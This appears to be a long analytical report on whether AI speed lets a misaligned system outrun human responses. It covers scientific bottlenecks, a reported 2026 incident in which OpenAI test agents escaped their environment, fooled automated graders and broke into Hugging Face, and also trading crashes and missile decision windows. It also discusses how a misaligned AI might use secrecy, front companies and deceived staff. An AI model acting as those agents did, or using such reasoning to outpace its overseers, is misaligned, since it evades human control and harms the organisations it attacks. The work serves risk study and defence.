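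To reason about the cases between, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to something is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. For example, an air force with more pilots than planes gains almost nothing from another pilot. Amodei proposes to ask in the same way how much a task would benefit from more intelligence, and what is in short supply once intelligence is plentiful.

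The returns to speed fall off quickly, as in the project with 60 days of thinking and 40 of waiting. But Amodei's notion of intelligence includes more than speed. A better thinker might also shorten the waiting, for example by choosing more informative experiments, and the returns would then fall less steeply.

He lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do, one of which is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own rate, and many experiments must happen in sequence because each builds on the last. Developing a cancer cure may therefore take some minimum time, however intelligent the developer.

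Another limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Kelly uses nearly the same example, but Amodei adds that a superintelligence might help people build a bigger accelerator sooner.

Intrinsic complexity makes some things unpredictable for anyone. One example is the motion of three bodies that pull on one another, where small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, making the starting measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the prediction by only about ten days, and making it a million times more accurate extends it by only about twenty.

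Constraints from humans include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. For example, legal requirements for clinical trials slow drug approval. The last constraints are physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei thinks these factors would severely restrict a powerful AI at first, but that over time it would find ways around many of them, though not around physical laws. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, and better medicine could make some trials smaller or unnecessary. He expects the rate of major discoveries in biology to rise at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10.

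He considers even a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years possible, but strongly doubts that anyone could get a hundred years of progress in one year, although a thousand years in ten is the same average rate. The length of the effort matters because experiments and new equipment need a certain number of successive rounds, which take time even if thousands of projects run side by side. A ten-year effort has time for these rounds, but they might take up most of a single year.

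His evidence that ideas are often the scarce factor is mostly historical. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR gene editing, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes generally. This suggests that better thinking could have brought the method forward by years. The example doesn't show how long the laboratory work would have taken once someone had the idea.

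In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one reader doubted that anyone could be confident the bottlenecks have no shortcuts. Amodei would agree about most of the bottlenecks. He and the reader disagree about how soon a much smarter AI would find the shortcuts, and there is little evidence on that because nobody has seen such an AI try.

### Which limits would hold for a misaligned AI

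Amodei says that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to do its work. He adds that an unaligned AI again raises the subject of risk, which his essay mostly leaves aside. His five factors are still a useful checklist for an unaligned AI, because only some of them depend on what the AI wants.

Physical laws apply fully to a misaligned AI, so cells it cultured would grow no faster than anyone else's. Intrinsic complexity also limits it, because long plans are fragile if they depend on predicting what thousands of people will do. It could avoid some other delays, for instance by acting on its own where a company would wait for a committee. It could steal existing data, but new measurements would still have to be made.

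Constraints from humans change the most when an AI is misaligned. Some work only because people choose to obey them, and a misaligned AI could ignore these and proceed without patients' consent or a permit. Others work because someone enforces them. An AI willing to commit burglary still has to get through a locked door, and breaking in may alert people.

Secrecy also causes delays that an honest project avoids. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and their makers could openly hire staff, order materials and ask governments for help. An AI hiding its purpose would need front companies or deceived employees to do the same. Ignoring the rules could still save it time overall, especially if its goal requires less care than making a medicine. But simply subtracting the delays that human constraints cause could overestimate the saving, because people who find out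 may try to stop the AI.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI could achieve anything important entirely inside computers before people respond. Critch's argument about fast machines and Sandberg's about a cybernetic gap both suggest that it could. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few tasks to need superhuman speed, and trust narrow tools to handle those. Kelly doesn't discuss the possibility. Even if an AI has time to act inside computers before people respond, that matters only if it can use the time to gain something valuable or to do damage that people can't repair.

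Kelly, Yudkowsky and Amodei also disagree about whether thought can replace experiments. If experiments must run one after another, the wait is roughly the number of rounds times the length of each. Twenty rounds of three weeks take 60 weeks, and a planner who needed only five rounds would wait 15 weeks. Kelly stresses the length of each round, which thinking can't change, while Yudkowsky stresses the number of rounds a poor thinker wastes. Amodei thinks that better thinkers would need fewer rounds but would still need some.

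The writers also differ, less explicitly, on how fast industry can grow. Narayanan and Kapoor's history of electrification suggests that this growth takes decades, but factory owners spent much of that time learning to use the new technology. An AI running its own factories would not have to persuade factory owners, but it would still need machines, materials and energy, unless Yudkowsky is right that molecular machines could make ordinary factories unnecessary.

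Finally, they differ on whether a digital gain would last until the slow physical work was done. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences that limit the damage and let people recover. Critch leaves the question open. Amodei's framework doesn't address it, because it concerns work like curing cancer, which hardly anyone would try to stop. A misaligned AI that took five years to work around the physical limits would have to keep its computers, money and helpers throughout, while people looked for ways to take them back.

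## Computer intrusions: do fast attackers outrun defenders?

Almost everything inside a computer network responds within seconds, so fast thinking should help more in an intrusion than in most other actions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and both companies later published detailed timelines. The agents had more than two days inside before anyone cut them off. But the defenders took so long to understand what was happening that a good team of human intruders might have had enough time too.

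### Where an intruder's time goes

An intruder usually starts by studying the target and looking for a way in. After getting into one computer, the intruder tries to gain more control over it, moves on to others, and finally steals, changes or destroys something. Each stage mixes thinking with waiting, as this rough breakdown shows.

| Stage | Thinking | Waiting on machines | Waiting on people |
|---|---|---|---|
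| Studying the target | Deciding what is worth trying | Seconds to hours for searches | Little |
| Getting in | Finding a weakness, often the hardest part | Seconds to minutes for each attempt | Hours or days, if the plan is to deceive an employee |
| Gaining more control | Working out what the first computer can reach | Seconds to minutes | Little, unless an administrator has to do something first |
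| Moving to other computers | Choosing a route | Seconds to minutes | Little |
| Reaching the goal | Recognising what is valuable | Minutes to hours for large files | Days, if a victim has to pay |

A skilled intruder in an unfamiliar network spends most of the time deciding what to try next, because that is the hard part and the computers respond quickly. The thinking time K is then large and the waiting time W small, which is where a high speed factor helps most. It helps much less when the plan involves people. An AI that needs an employee to answer an email on Friday night may have to wait until Monday. Large thefts also take time, since copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours.

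### Fast attacks that need no fast thinking

Security firms often measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the time between gaining access to one computer and moving to another. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In one case, the intruders began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike sells protection against intrusions, so it has an interest in alarming figures, and these come from cases its own analysts tracked. It says that intruders moved 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes for that year, and it attributes the increase partly to AI. But its average doesn't separate intruders who used AI from those who used ordinary scripts.

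A person can read only about a hundred words in 27 seconds, so the fastest intruder was almost certainly running a script or following a practised routine. A model that writes 750 tokens a second could produce about 15,000 words of reasoning in the same time. Even at the ordinary 65 tokens a second, a model could write a novel's length of text within the average breakout time of 29 minutes. AI could therefore reason during a stage of the attack that now moves too quickly for people to do so. It is unclear how much this would help an attacker, since intruders with scripts are already fast.

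The Slammer worm of January 2003 did no reasoning as it spread. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. David Moore and colleagues, who analysed the outbreak that year, estimated that the number of infected computers initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000. At the initial rate, one infected computer would have become 75,000 in a little over two minutes, but the copies sent so much traffic that they clogged the connections they needed to spread.

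The program was 376 bytes long, about as much text as three or four sentences, and its author had done all the thinking before releasing it. Nobody could organise a response in ten minutes. Most of the owners who escaped had also prepared in advance, by installing a patch that Microsoft had published six months earlier.

A misaligned AI could write a worm like Slammer slowly, and the worm could still spread faster than defenders could respond. But Slammer could not adapt. It relied on a single flaw and could not infect a computer whose owner had fixed that flaw. Fast reasoning would help an attacker most if its first plan failed and it needed another before defenders caught up.

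### Four and a half days in July

The agents at OpenAI could change their plans. They were working on a test of hacking skills in an isolated environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to May, when agents began leaving one another messages in a shared software service that they were supposed to use only for downloads. The table combines OpenAI's dates with those in Hugging Face's timeline.

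| Date (2026) | The agents | The people |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Take control of the shared service inside OpenAI | Investigate an alert and decide that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overload the service, which goes down | Find the takeover, switch the service off and begin fixes |
| 7 July | | Resume the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reach the internet by a new route | |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First action that Hugging Face recovered | |
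| 11 July | First run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | |
| 12 July | Have administrator control in several groups of servers | |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last action that Hugging Face recovered | Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Take control of more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigates an alert |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
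| 25 July | | OpenAI stops all use of the main model involved |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to passages quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The first and last actions are 107 hours and 46 minutes apart, an average of one action every 22 seconds across all the agents.

The pace was uneven. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) show 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July (one every 76 seconds) and 7,677 on 11 July (one every 11 seconds), with fewer on each of the next two days. The post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, instead describes two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a final day of intense activity, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites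 open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Hugging Face's counts, which put the busiest day in the middle, seem more reliable because they come directly from the recovered logs.

Most of the actions failed. In Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, a Hugging Face employee also describes the agents as fairly cautious. Whenever they sent a destructive command to the company's cloud provider, they used a mode that only simulates the result. The case therefore shows how quickly AI agents could gain control of another company's computers, but not how much damage they could have done if they had tried.

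### Speed or numbers

One person could not take an action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. At one action a minute for eight hours a day, 17,600 actions would take a person 37 working days. But a team of ten could do them in four days, so the rate alone is weak evidence of how fast each agent was thinking.

It also doesn't show how many agents were needed. A model that writes 65 tokens a second produces about 1,400 tokens in 22 seconds, which is enough for some reasoning and a command. If the computers responded quickly, a single agent running continuously at ordinary speed could have kept up the average rate.

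According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies the risks of AI, count about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and about 700 in the attack. Dividing 17,600 actions among 700 agents gives about 25 each, or one about every four hours. That understates how busy they were, because the agents joined gradually and many may have worked only briefly. Hugging Face also recovered its log from a single outside computer that the agents used as a base, so the log may be missing what some of them did elsewhere. Still, agents would not need to think faster than people to produce these numbers.

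The intervals between important steps give a better idea of serial speed. According to noze, the agents gained full control of one Hugging Face server at 19:53 UTC on 11 July, joined the company's private network at 21:23, and obtained administrator rights over several groups of servers at 22:43. They acted every 11 seconds on average that day, but the main advances came 80 or 90 minutes apart. OpenAI's report says the agents went from running code in one place to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. An expert human team could plausibly have moved at a similar pace, though nobody has tried the same route with people.

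Running many agents at once can shorten an intrusion because much of the work is search. Suppose one idea in 200 will work for the next step, and each attempt takes a minute of thinking and four minutes of waiting for a computer to respond. One agent needs 200 attempts on average, or nearly 17 hours. An agent that thinks ten times faster still needs almost 14 hours, because it saves only 54 seconds per attempt. A hundred agents at the original speed, all trying different ideas, need about 13 minutes. If the computers responded instantly, thinking ten times faster would help about as much as having ten agents.

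The agents also shared what they found. According to METR, one of them discovered a way to obtain files from Hugging Face, and hundreds were using it within hours. Sharing took extra work. The 1,200 agents sent about 70,000 messages, four for every action in Hugging Face's log, although many were about other things, such as fooling the test's automatic scorer. The steps still had to happen in order, but a large group could find each one sooner.

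Hugging Face's own explanation also emphasises scale. Its engineers, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, write that the weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human attacker could have found and used them. The difference, they write, was that the agents tested a great many paths, quickly replaced the ones that failed, and returned to earlier leads. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* puts more weight on speed but agrees that the techniques were not new.

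### How models fare without an opponent

Tests in a simulated network make it easier to compare one model with one person. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first surveying the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. The estimate isn't based on timing people, so it could be well off for a particular expert.

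Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the exercise, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI, a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Newer models have come out since, so these rates probably understate what current models can do.

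Comparing speed also requires knowing how many hours the successful attempts took. AISI plots the models' progress against the number of tokens they used, which does not convert neatly into hours. Writing ten million tokens one after another at 65 a second would take 43 hours, more than twice the 20 hours estimated for a human. But an agent's total usually includes a lot of text that it rereads at every step, and models read much faster than they write, so the successful runs could have taken much less than 20 hours. The published success rates show that a model can carry out a long attack by itself, but not that it can do so before someone responds.

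The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder, so a model could make noisy mistakes without consequence. The response time R in the race condition was therefore effectively unlimited. Real defenders would add a time limit and force the attacker to choose between moving quickly and staying hidden.

### What the defenders were waiting for

Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts its security alerts, and that a combination of signals eventually revealed the break-in. According to noze, several of the company's tools had already produced warnings, but nobody had connected them or raised their priority during the attack. SANS, which trains security staff, notes that each early probe seemed too minor to prompt a person to investigate.

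Lowering that level would cause many more false alarms. Suppose a company records a million events a day, and its software wrongly flags one in 10,000. That makes 100 false alarms a day, and at 15 minutes each, reviewing them would occupy about three analysts full time. Letting the software disconnect servers on every alarm would avoid the delay but interrupt the business 100 times a day. Defenders often respond slowly because they need to be confident before they do something disruptive, so faster thinking helps only if it also makes them more confident.

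The weekend probably mattered too. Hugging Face says that the intruder moved through its systems "over a weekend", and 11 and 12 July 2026 were a Saturday and a Sunday. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one calls a responder within minutes on any day. Hugging Face took about two and a half days to cut off access after the first command ran on its servers. The agents needed 13 hours for their work, so intruders four times slower would have needed about 52 hours and would still have finished. If Hugging Face had cut off access within three hours, the agents would have had to work more than four times as fast to finish.

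OpenAI had more warning and took longer. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The alert on 27 June came a day after agents had taken over the shared service. Responders investigated it promptly, linked it to the test, and decided the test could continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders of detection and response still did not know about the message board, or understand its importance, when they resumed testing on 7 July. Working faster would hardly have helped people who had the relevant facts and misjudged them.

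Once OpenAI's staff understood the problem, they could act fast. In the first hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Switching off the model took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down every job using that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

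The agents may have been easier to catch than a hostile AI would be. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic graders. A more careful intruder could make fewer attempts and spread them over weeks, giving up speed to avoid notice. But Hugging Face's engineers write that the thousands of failures hid the path that worked, so making many attempts may also conceal an attack for a while.

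### Fixing flaws and rebuilding servers

Detecting an intruder does not remove the weakness that let it in. To correct a flaw in widely used software, someone has to write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Thousands of organisations then have to install it, and often restart machines they would rather keep running. AI can speed up writing the fix, but much of the remaining time is spent waiting.

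A fix also arrives too late if attackers use a flaw before anyone else knows about it. CrowdStrike, another vendor, says that attackers had exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before their public disclosure, though the share would be lower if it counted flaws that nobody exploited. A published flaw can also help an attacker who reads the announcement before the owner does. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI used a recently announced flaw on a machine that still had it.

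Fixing one flaw may delay an attacker only briefly if the attacker can find another. OpenAI spent 5 and 6 July closing the route its agents had used to reach the internet, and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached it again by a different route. Fast searching was an advantage here because each repair takes a team a day or two, and the attacker can start looking again at once.

After an intrusion, the owners also have to remove whatever the intruder left behind. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the passwords and keys that the agents might have seen. It was hard to tell which ones to replace, because a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that a more thorough method recovered. OpenAI had a similar problem on 19 July, when agents running a different model found material left over from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator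 access.

SANS recommends rebuilding from copies known to be clean instead of reconstructing everything the attacker did. This is quicker than a full investigation and does not rely on the attacker's records, which at Hugging Face included test code that looked like malicious software. Rebuilding makes the machines safe again, but it cannot retrieve information that someone has copied. Hugging Face could recover its servers, but the attacker had already taken the private test solutions. Whether an AI could keep control of captured computers for the months that physical projects need is a separate question.

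### When both sides are fast

AI also speeds up some of the defenders' work. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but much of the work was blocked by their safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own computers. Other defenders can avoid this delay by choosing and testing a model before they need it.

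One might expect equally fast machines on both sides to cancel out, but they don't. Write K_a and W_a for the attackers' thinking and waiting times, and K_d and W_d for the defenders'. If both sides think s times faster than people, the attackers win when

K_a/s + W_a < K_d/s + W_d

As s grows, both thinking terms shrink towards zero, and the side with less waiting wins. For example, an attack might take 20 hours of thinking and one hour of waiting. The defenders might need six hours of thinking to recognise it and eight hours of waiting, mostly because nobody with the authority to disconnect the servers is awake. The last column shows defenders who have agreed in advance on when to disconnect, and so wait only half an hour.

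| Speed factor, both sides | Attack, hours | Defence with 8 hours of waiting | Defence with half an hour of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 14 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 8.1 | 0.6 |

At human speed, the slow defenders win by seven hours. When both sides run at twice that speed they tie, and at higher speeds the attackers win, because the defenders spent more of their time waiting to begin with. Defenders who agreed on the decision beforehand stay ahead at every speed.

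Real contests will not be so even. Attackers can choose when to start and need only one way in, but defenders know their own network and can prepare it. SANS recommends planting false passwords and imitation servers, because AI agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. An agent that tries a false password wastes time and sets off an alarm that is unlikely to be a mistake, since no employee has a reason to use that password. This makes automatic disconnection easier to justify.

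How far defenders can go in disconnecting systems depends on what they are protecting. A company that hosts AI models can disconnect some of its servers for an afternoon, though this would inconvenience its customers. Disconnecting a hospital's systems may do as much harm as the intruder would, and an attacker who learned what triggers the disconnection could set it off on purpose.

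## Financial markets: what machine speed can and cannot win

For about twenty years, software has traded shares faster than people can follow. When it went wrong, people sometimes took most of an hour to stop it, and one firm lost hundreds of millions of dollars. But the fastest trading leaves no time for reasoning. A misaligned AI would also probably find it easier to disrupt a market than to keep a large gain.

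### Why being first pays

On an electronic exchange, a computer matches orders to buy with orders to sell, and it usually fills orders at the same price in the order they arrived. If news makes a share more valuable, the first buyer gets the old price and later buyers pay more. A trader with a better analysis may get nothing if their order arrives a millisecond late. Sandberg cites a claim that a one-millisecond lead is worth between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

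Trading firms spend heavily to save tiny amounts of time. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, mention a new transatlantic cable that would save traders five milliseconds, and a chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds. This speed comes from equipment and from being close to the exchange, so an AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would still have to rent the cable or lay one.

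| Event | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| A specialised chip prepares a trade | 740 nanoseconds |
| A language model at 750 tokens a second writes one token | 1.3 milliseconds |
| A chess grandmaster realises that her king is in checkmate | 650 milliseconds |
| A person notices something and reacts | about 1 second |
| The main fall in share futures on 6 May 2010 | 4.5 minutes |
| Knight Capital's faulty orders in August 2012 | 45 minutes |
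| Settlement of a US share trade | 1 business day |

Settlement is the step at which the shares and the money change hands. Until then the two sides have only a binding agreement.

### Four and a half minutes in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close. They fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff from the SEC, which regulates US share trading, and from its counterpart for futures jointly investigated this "flash crash". The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their report.

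A mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and soon began reselling them, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. At the worst point, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, mostly back and forth, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The program finished the sale in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of 75,000 contracts, with people doing part of the trading, had taken the company more than five hours.

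The E-Mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and by the end there were hardly any buyers left. Duffy (2010), chairman of the company that runs the futures exchange, told the US Senate that sales of 1,100 contracts had moved the price by 12.75 points in about half a second. That is a fall of 1.2% on roughly $60 million of selling. An automatic exchange rule then paused trading for five seconds. That was too short for anyone to work out what was happening, but buy orders came in, and the price began to recover once trading resumed.

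CME Group, the exchange's owner, defended its rule by pointing out that shares had no such pause and kept falling. Many trading firms' systems had switched off automatically because prices had moved too far. Their staff had to decide whether the prices were real, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some sell orders were matched with placeholder bids of a penny. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m., about 15 minutes after the pause in futures.

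### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm began using new software on 1 August 2012, but a technician had forgotten to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On that server, a signal meant for the new code switched on a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that no longer registered when it had bought enough. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

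Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the same fault there.

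The account where the positions piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. At that morning's average rate, the faulty orders would have reached the limit in about a second.

Ordinary software did the trading in both cases. The episodes show how long people can take to stop a fast system, even one that is losing their own money, but not what a misaligned AI would intend.

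### Price moves shorter than a second

In a 2012 paper, published in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson and colleagues looked for much shorter episodes. They defined a crash as a run of at least ten downward ticks in a share's price, with no upward tick between them, that lowered the price by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. A spike was an equivalent rise. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes between 2006 and 2011, about a dozen on an average trading day. Some lasted only 25 milliseconds.

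Price crashes and spikes lasting more than a second followed a power law, as market moves often do, so each doubling in size made a move rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. They concluded that machines alone set the price at these time scales.

Their explanation is that very fast programs have to be simple. In their model, a program that remembers the last m price moves chooses from 2^(m+1) strategies, or 16 if m is 3. If 1,000 traders share 16 strategies, each strategy has more than 60 users on average, who all buy or sell together. Quadrupling the number of traders who act together quadruples the typical price swing, while quadrupling the number of independent traders only doubles it, because their trades partly cancel out.

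The model fits the data, but Johnson and colleagues had no records of who made the trades, so they inferred from the timing that no people were involved. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares data from 2007 and 2008 with data from 2014 and 2021, notes that human traders might also cause such events. One large order from a person can push a price through many levels before anyone has time to respond. Whether a person or a machine causes the event, nobody can intervene while it is happening.

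### Where reasoning on the spot pays

Programs that trade in microseconds apply rules that people worked out beforehand, and a language model is far too slow to replace them. A model running at 750 tokens a second writes one token in the time the trading chip could prepare 1,800 trades. GPT-6 Astra's 214-second wait before its first token would have lasted through most of the E-Mini's fall. A model could still help design the rules in advance, but its speed would then matter much less.

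Live reasoning is more useful when something happens that the rules don't cover. In 2013 the Israeli military sent a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur war of 1973, and oil prices jumped. A model that took five seconds to understand that the war was 40 years old would have missed the first jump, but it could have sold oil to anyone still buying at the higher price. Sandberg warns that once such a move has started, it can be irrational to act only on the truth. A trader who is right about the tweet still loses money if the price keeps rising for longer than the trader can hold the position.

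The flash crash left a longer opening. For about fifteen minutes, people were trying to find out whether the prices were real, and a model that worked this out in thirty seconds could have bought shares well below their value. But it would have needed money and an account ready. There were also few bargains, since more than 98% of the 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3 p.m. sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. Rivals with the same model would have competed for those bargains.

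### Circuit breakers and cancelled trades

A circuit breaker is a market rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far too fast. After the flash crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in certain stocks if the price moved by 10% within five minutes (Bloomberg Law, *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*). According to SIFMA (2020), the trade association of US securities firms, regulators also banned the placeholder quotes, and a new rule stopped trades outside a set price band. Separate rules can halt the whole market, and did so four times in March 2020 (MWCB Working Group, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group*, 2021).

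These rules take effect automatically and make the machines wait. A fifteen-minute trading halt gives people fifteen minutes to respond, however fast the machines are.

Sandberg objects that automatic safeguards catch only what their designers described, and he applies this to circuit breakers in particular, which he thinks create a false sense of security. The trigger has to fire whenever there is danger and only then, and few measurements are that good. In the Knight case, the SEC lists only 37 of the 154 stocks as moving by more than 10%, so a rule based on the price of a single stock would have missed most of the faulty trading. A limit on the firm's total position would have caught it. The objection is stronger when the opponent is intelligent, because exchanges publish their rules and an AI could keep each price move just below the trigger.

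Halts may also cause problems. An SEC memo describes an analysis by an outside firm, Cornerstone, which found that funds with more trading pauses on 24 August 2015, another turbulent day, had wider gaps between buying and selling prices. The turbulence could have caused both, but the pauses may have made the funds harder to price.

Exchanges can also undo trades afterwards. On the evening of the flash crash, they and the industry's self-regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., though purchases at half price stood.

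### Traders that react alike

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using advanced AI might take similar positions and then act the same way under stress, which would make a shock worse. The same crowding occurs in Johnson's model, but the traders there are much less capable. At the time of the report, autonomous AI trading models did not appear to be in widespread use. The committee also cited an International Monetary Fund finding that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms related to AI.

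According to techyes' *Autonomous AI could crash trading markets*, the committee warned that trading models may learn to manipulate markets for profit, or even to cause a crisis on purpose. Such a model would be very close to a misaligned AI. A model trained only to make money could do this without any larger plan if it discovered that turbulence is profitable.

By April 2026 the Bank of England was running simulations, and it told Parliament that it would test whether "herding" by AI agents could deepen a sell-off, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The bank's deputy governor for financial stability returned to the subject in June in a speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), she was concerned that agents could all respond in the same way to the same signal. She also doubted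 that people could realistically check everything the agents do, Euronext reports.

According to AGCC, a Scottish chamber of commerce, Breeden called for circuit breakers or kill switches that could "limit or stop trading market-wide". A person might press the switch too late, because the E-Mini's fall lasted less than five minutes. An automatic switch would be fast enough but would need a trigger, and Sandberg's objection would apply to it too.

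### What an AI could keep

The blogger who reprinted the flash crash summary asked what would stop a hostile country from spending $10 billion to disrupt the markets. Probably not much would stop it on a day when buyers are already nervous. When the E-Mini hit its lowest point, the mutual fund company's program had sold only about $1.9 billion of contracts, though others were selling too. But the indices closed higher than they had been just before the sudden fall, about 3% below the previous day. A disruption that brief would be useful to a misaligned AI mainly as a distraction.

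Keeping a profit is harder than making one. The money arrives in an account that belongs to someone, and a broker or a court can freeze it. Exchanges also keep records of orders, although investigators may need years to interpret them. In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the 2010 flash crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He had been free to use his profits until then, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and manipulation the next year.

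Profits from ordinary trading would attract less attention, but they take time to build up. A trader who starts with $1 million and doubles it every year, which hardly any fund manages, needs ten years to reach $1 billion. Thinking faster shortens that time only if it leads to better trades. Large sums are also harder to invest, because a big order moves the price against the buyer.

Theft can be much quicker, particularly theft of cryptocurrency, because transfers are usually final within minutes and no exchange can cancel them. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. An AI that stole as much could pay people to work for it, but it would first have to find people willing to accept stolen coins while investigators traced each payment on a public ledger.

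## Military and infrastructure crises with minutes to decide

An exchange can halt trading while people work out what has happened, but nobody can pause a missile in flight or a collapsing electricity grid. In a crisis window, someone must make a choice before anyone can check it, because the evidence needed to settle the matter will arrive too late for action to help. A very fast AI could consider its options carefully while people were still reading the first alert. But it would have to wait for the same evidence, and people still hold the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

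### How long a missile takes

Sandberg puts the flight time of a nuclear missile at about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for the two governments to talk by telephone, and at 5 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. Basic physics gives similar figures. On the path that takes the least energy, a missile covers a short distance d in roughly √(2d/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The flight would take a little over six minutes for the roughly 690 kilometres between Islamabad and Delhi, and a faster missile on a flatter path would arrive sooner. The corresponding calculation for the 7,800 kilometres between Moscow and Washington, which has to account for the curve of the Earth, gives about 28 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast would arrive much sooner.

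Leaders get only part of that time. Suppose, for illustration, that sensors and officers need four minutes to detect a launch and judge whether it is real, and that an order to fire back takes another four to reach the crews and take effect. That leaves 20 minutes for a decision in Washington and none in Delhi. Even if an AI judged the launch instantly and the sensors took no time, Delhi would have only two minutes.

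A government in that position can decide in advance and let officers or machines carry out the decision, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous. Or it can keep weapons that would survive a first attack, such as missiles on submarines, and wait to see whether the warheads land. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the effect of AI on stability depends fundamentally on these "second-strike" forces. A government confident in these forces doesn't have to decide before the warheads land, so it gains much less from saving a few minutes of analysis.

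### A false alarm in 1983

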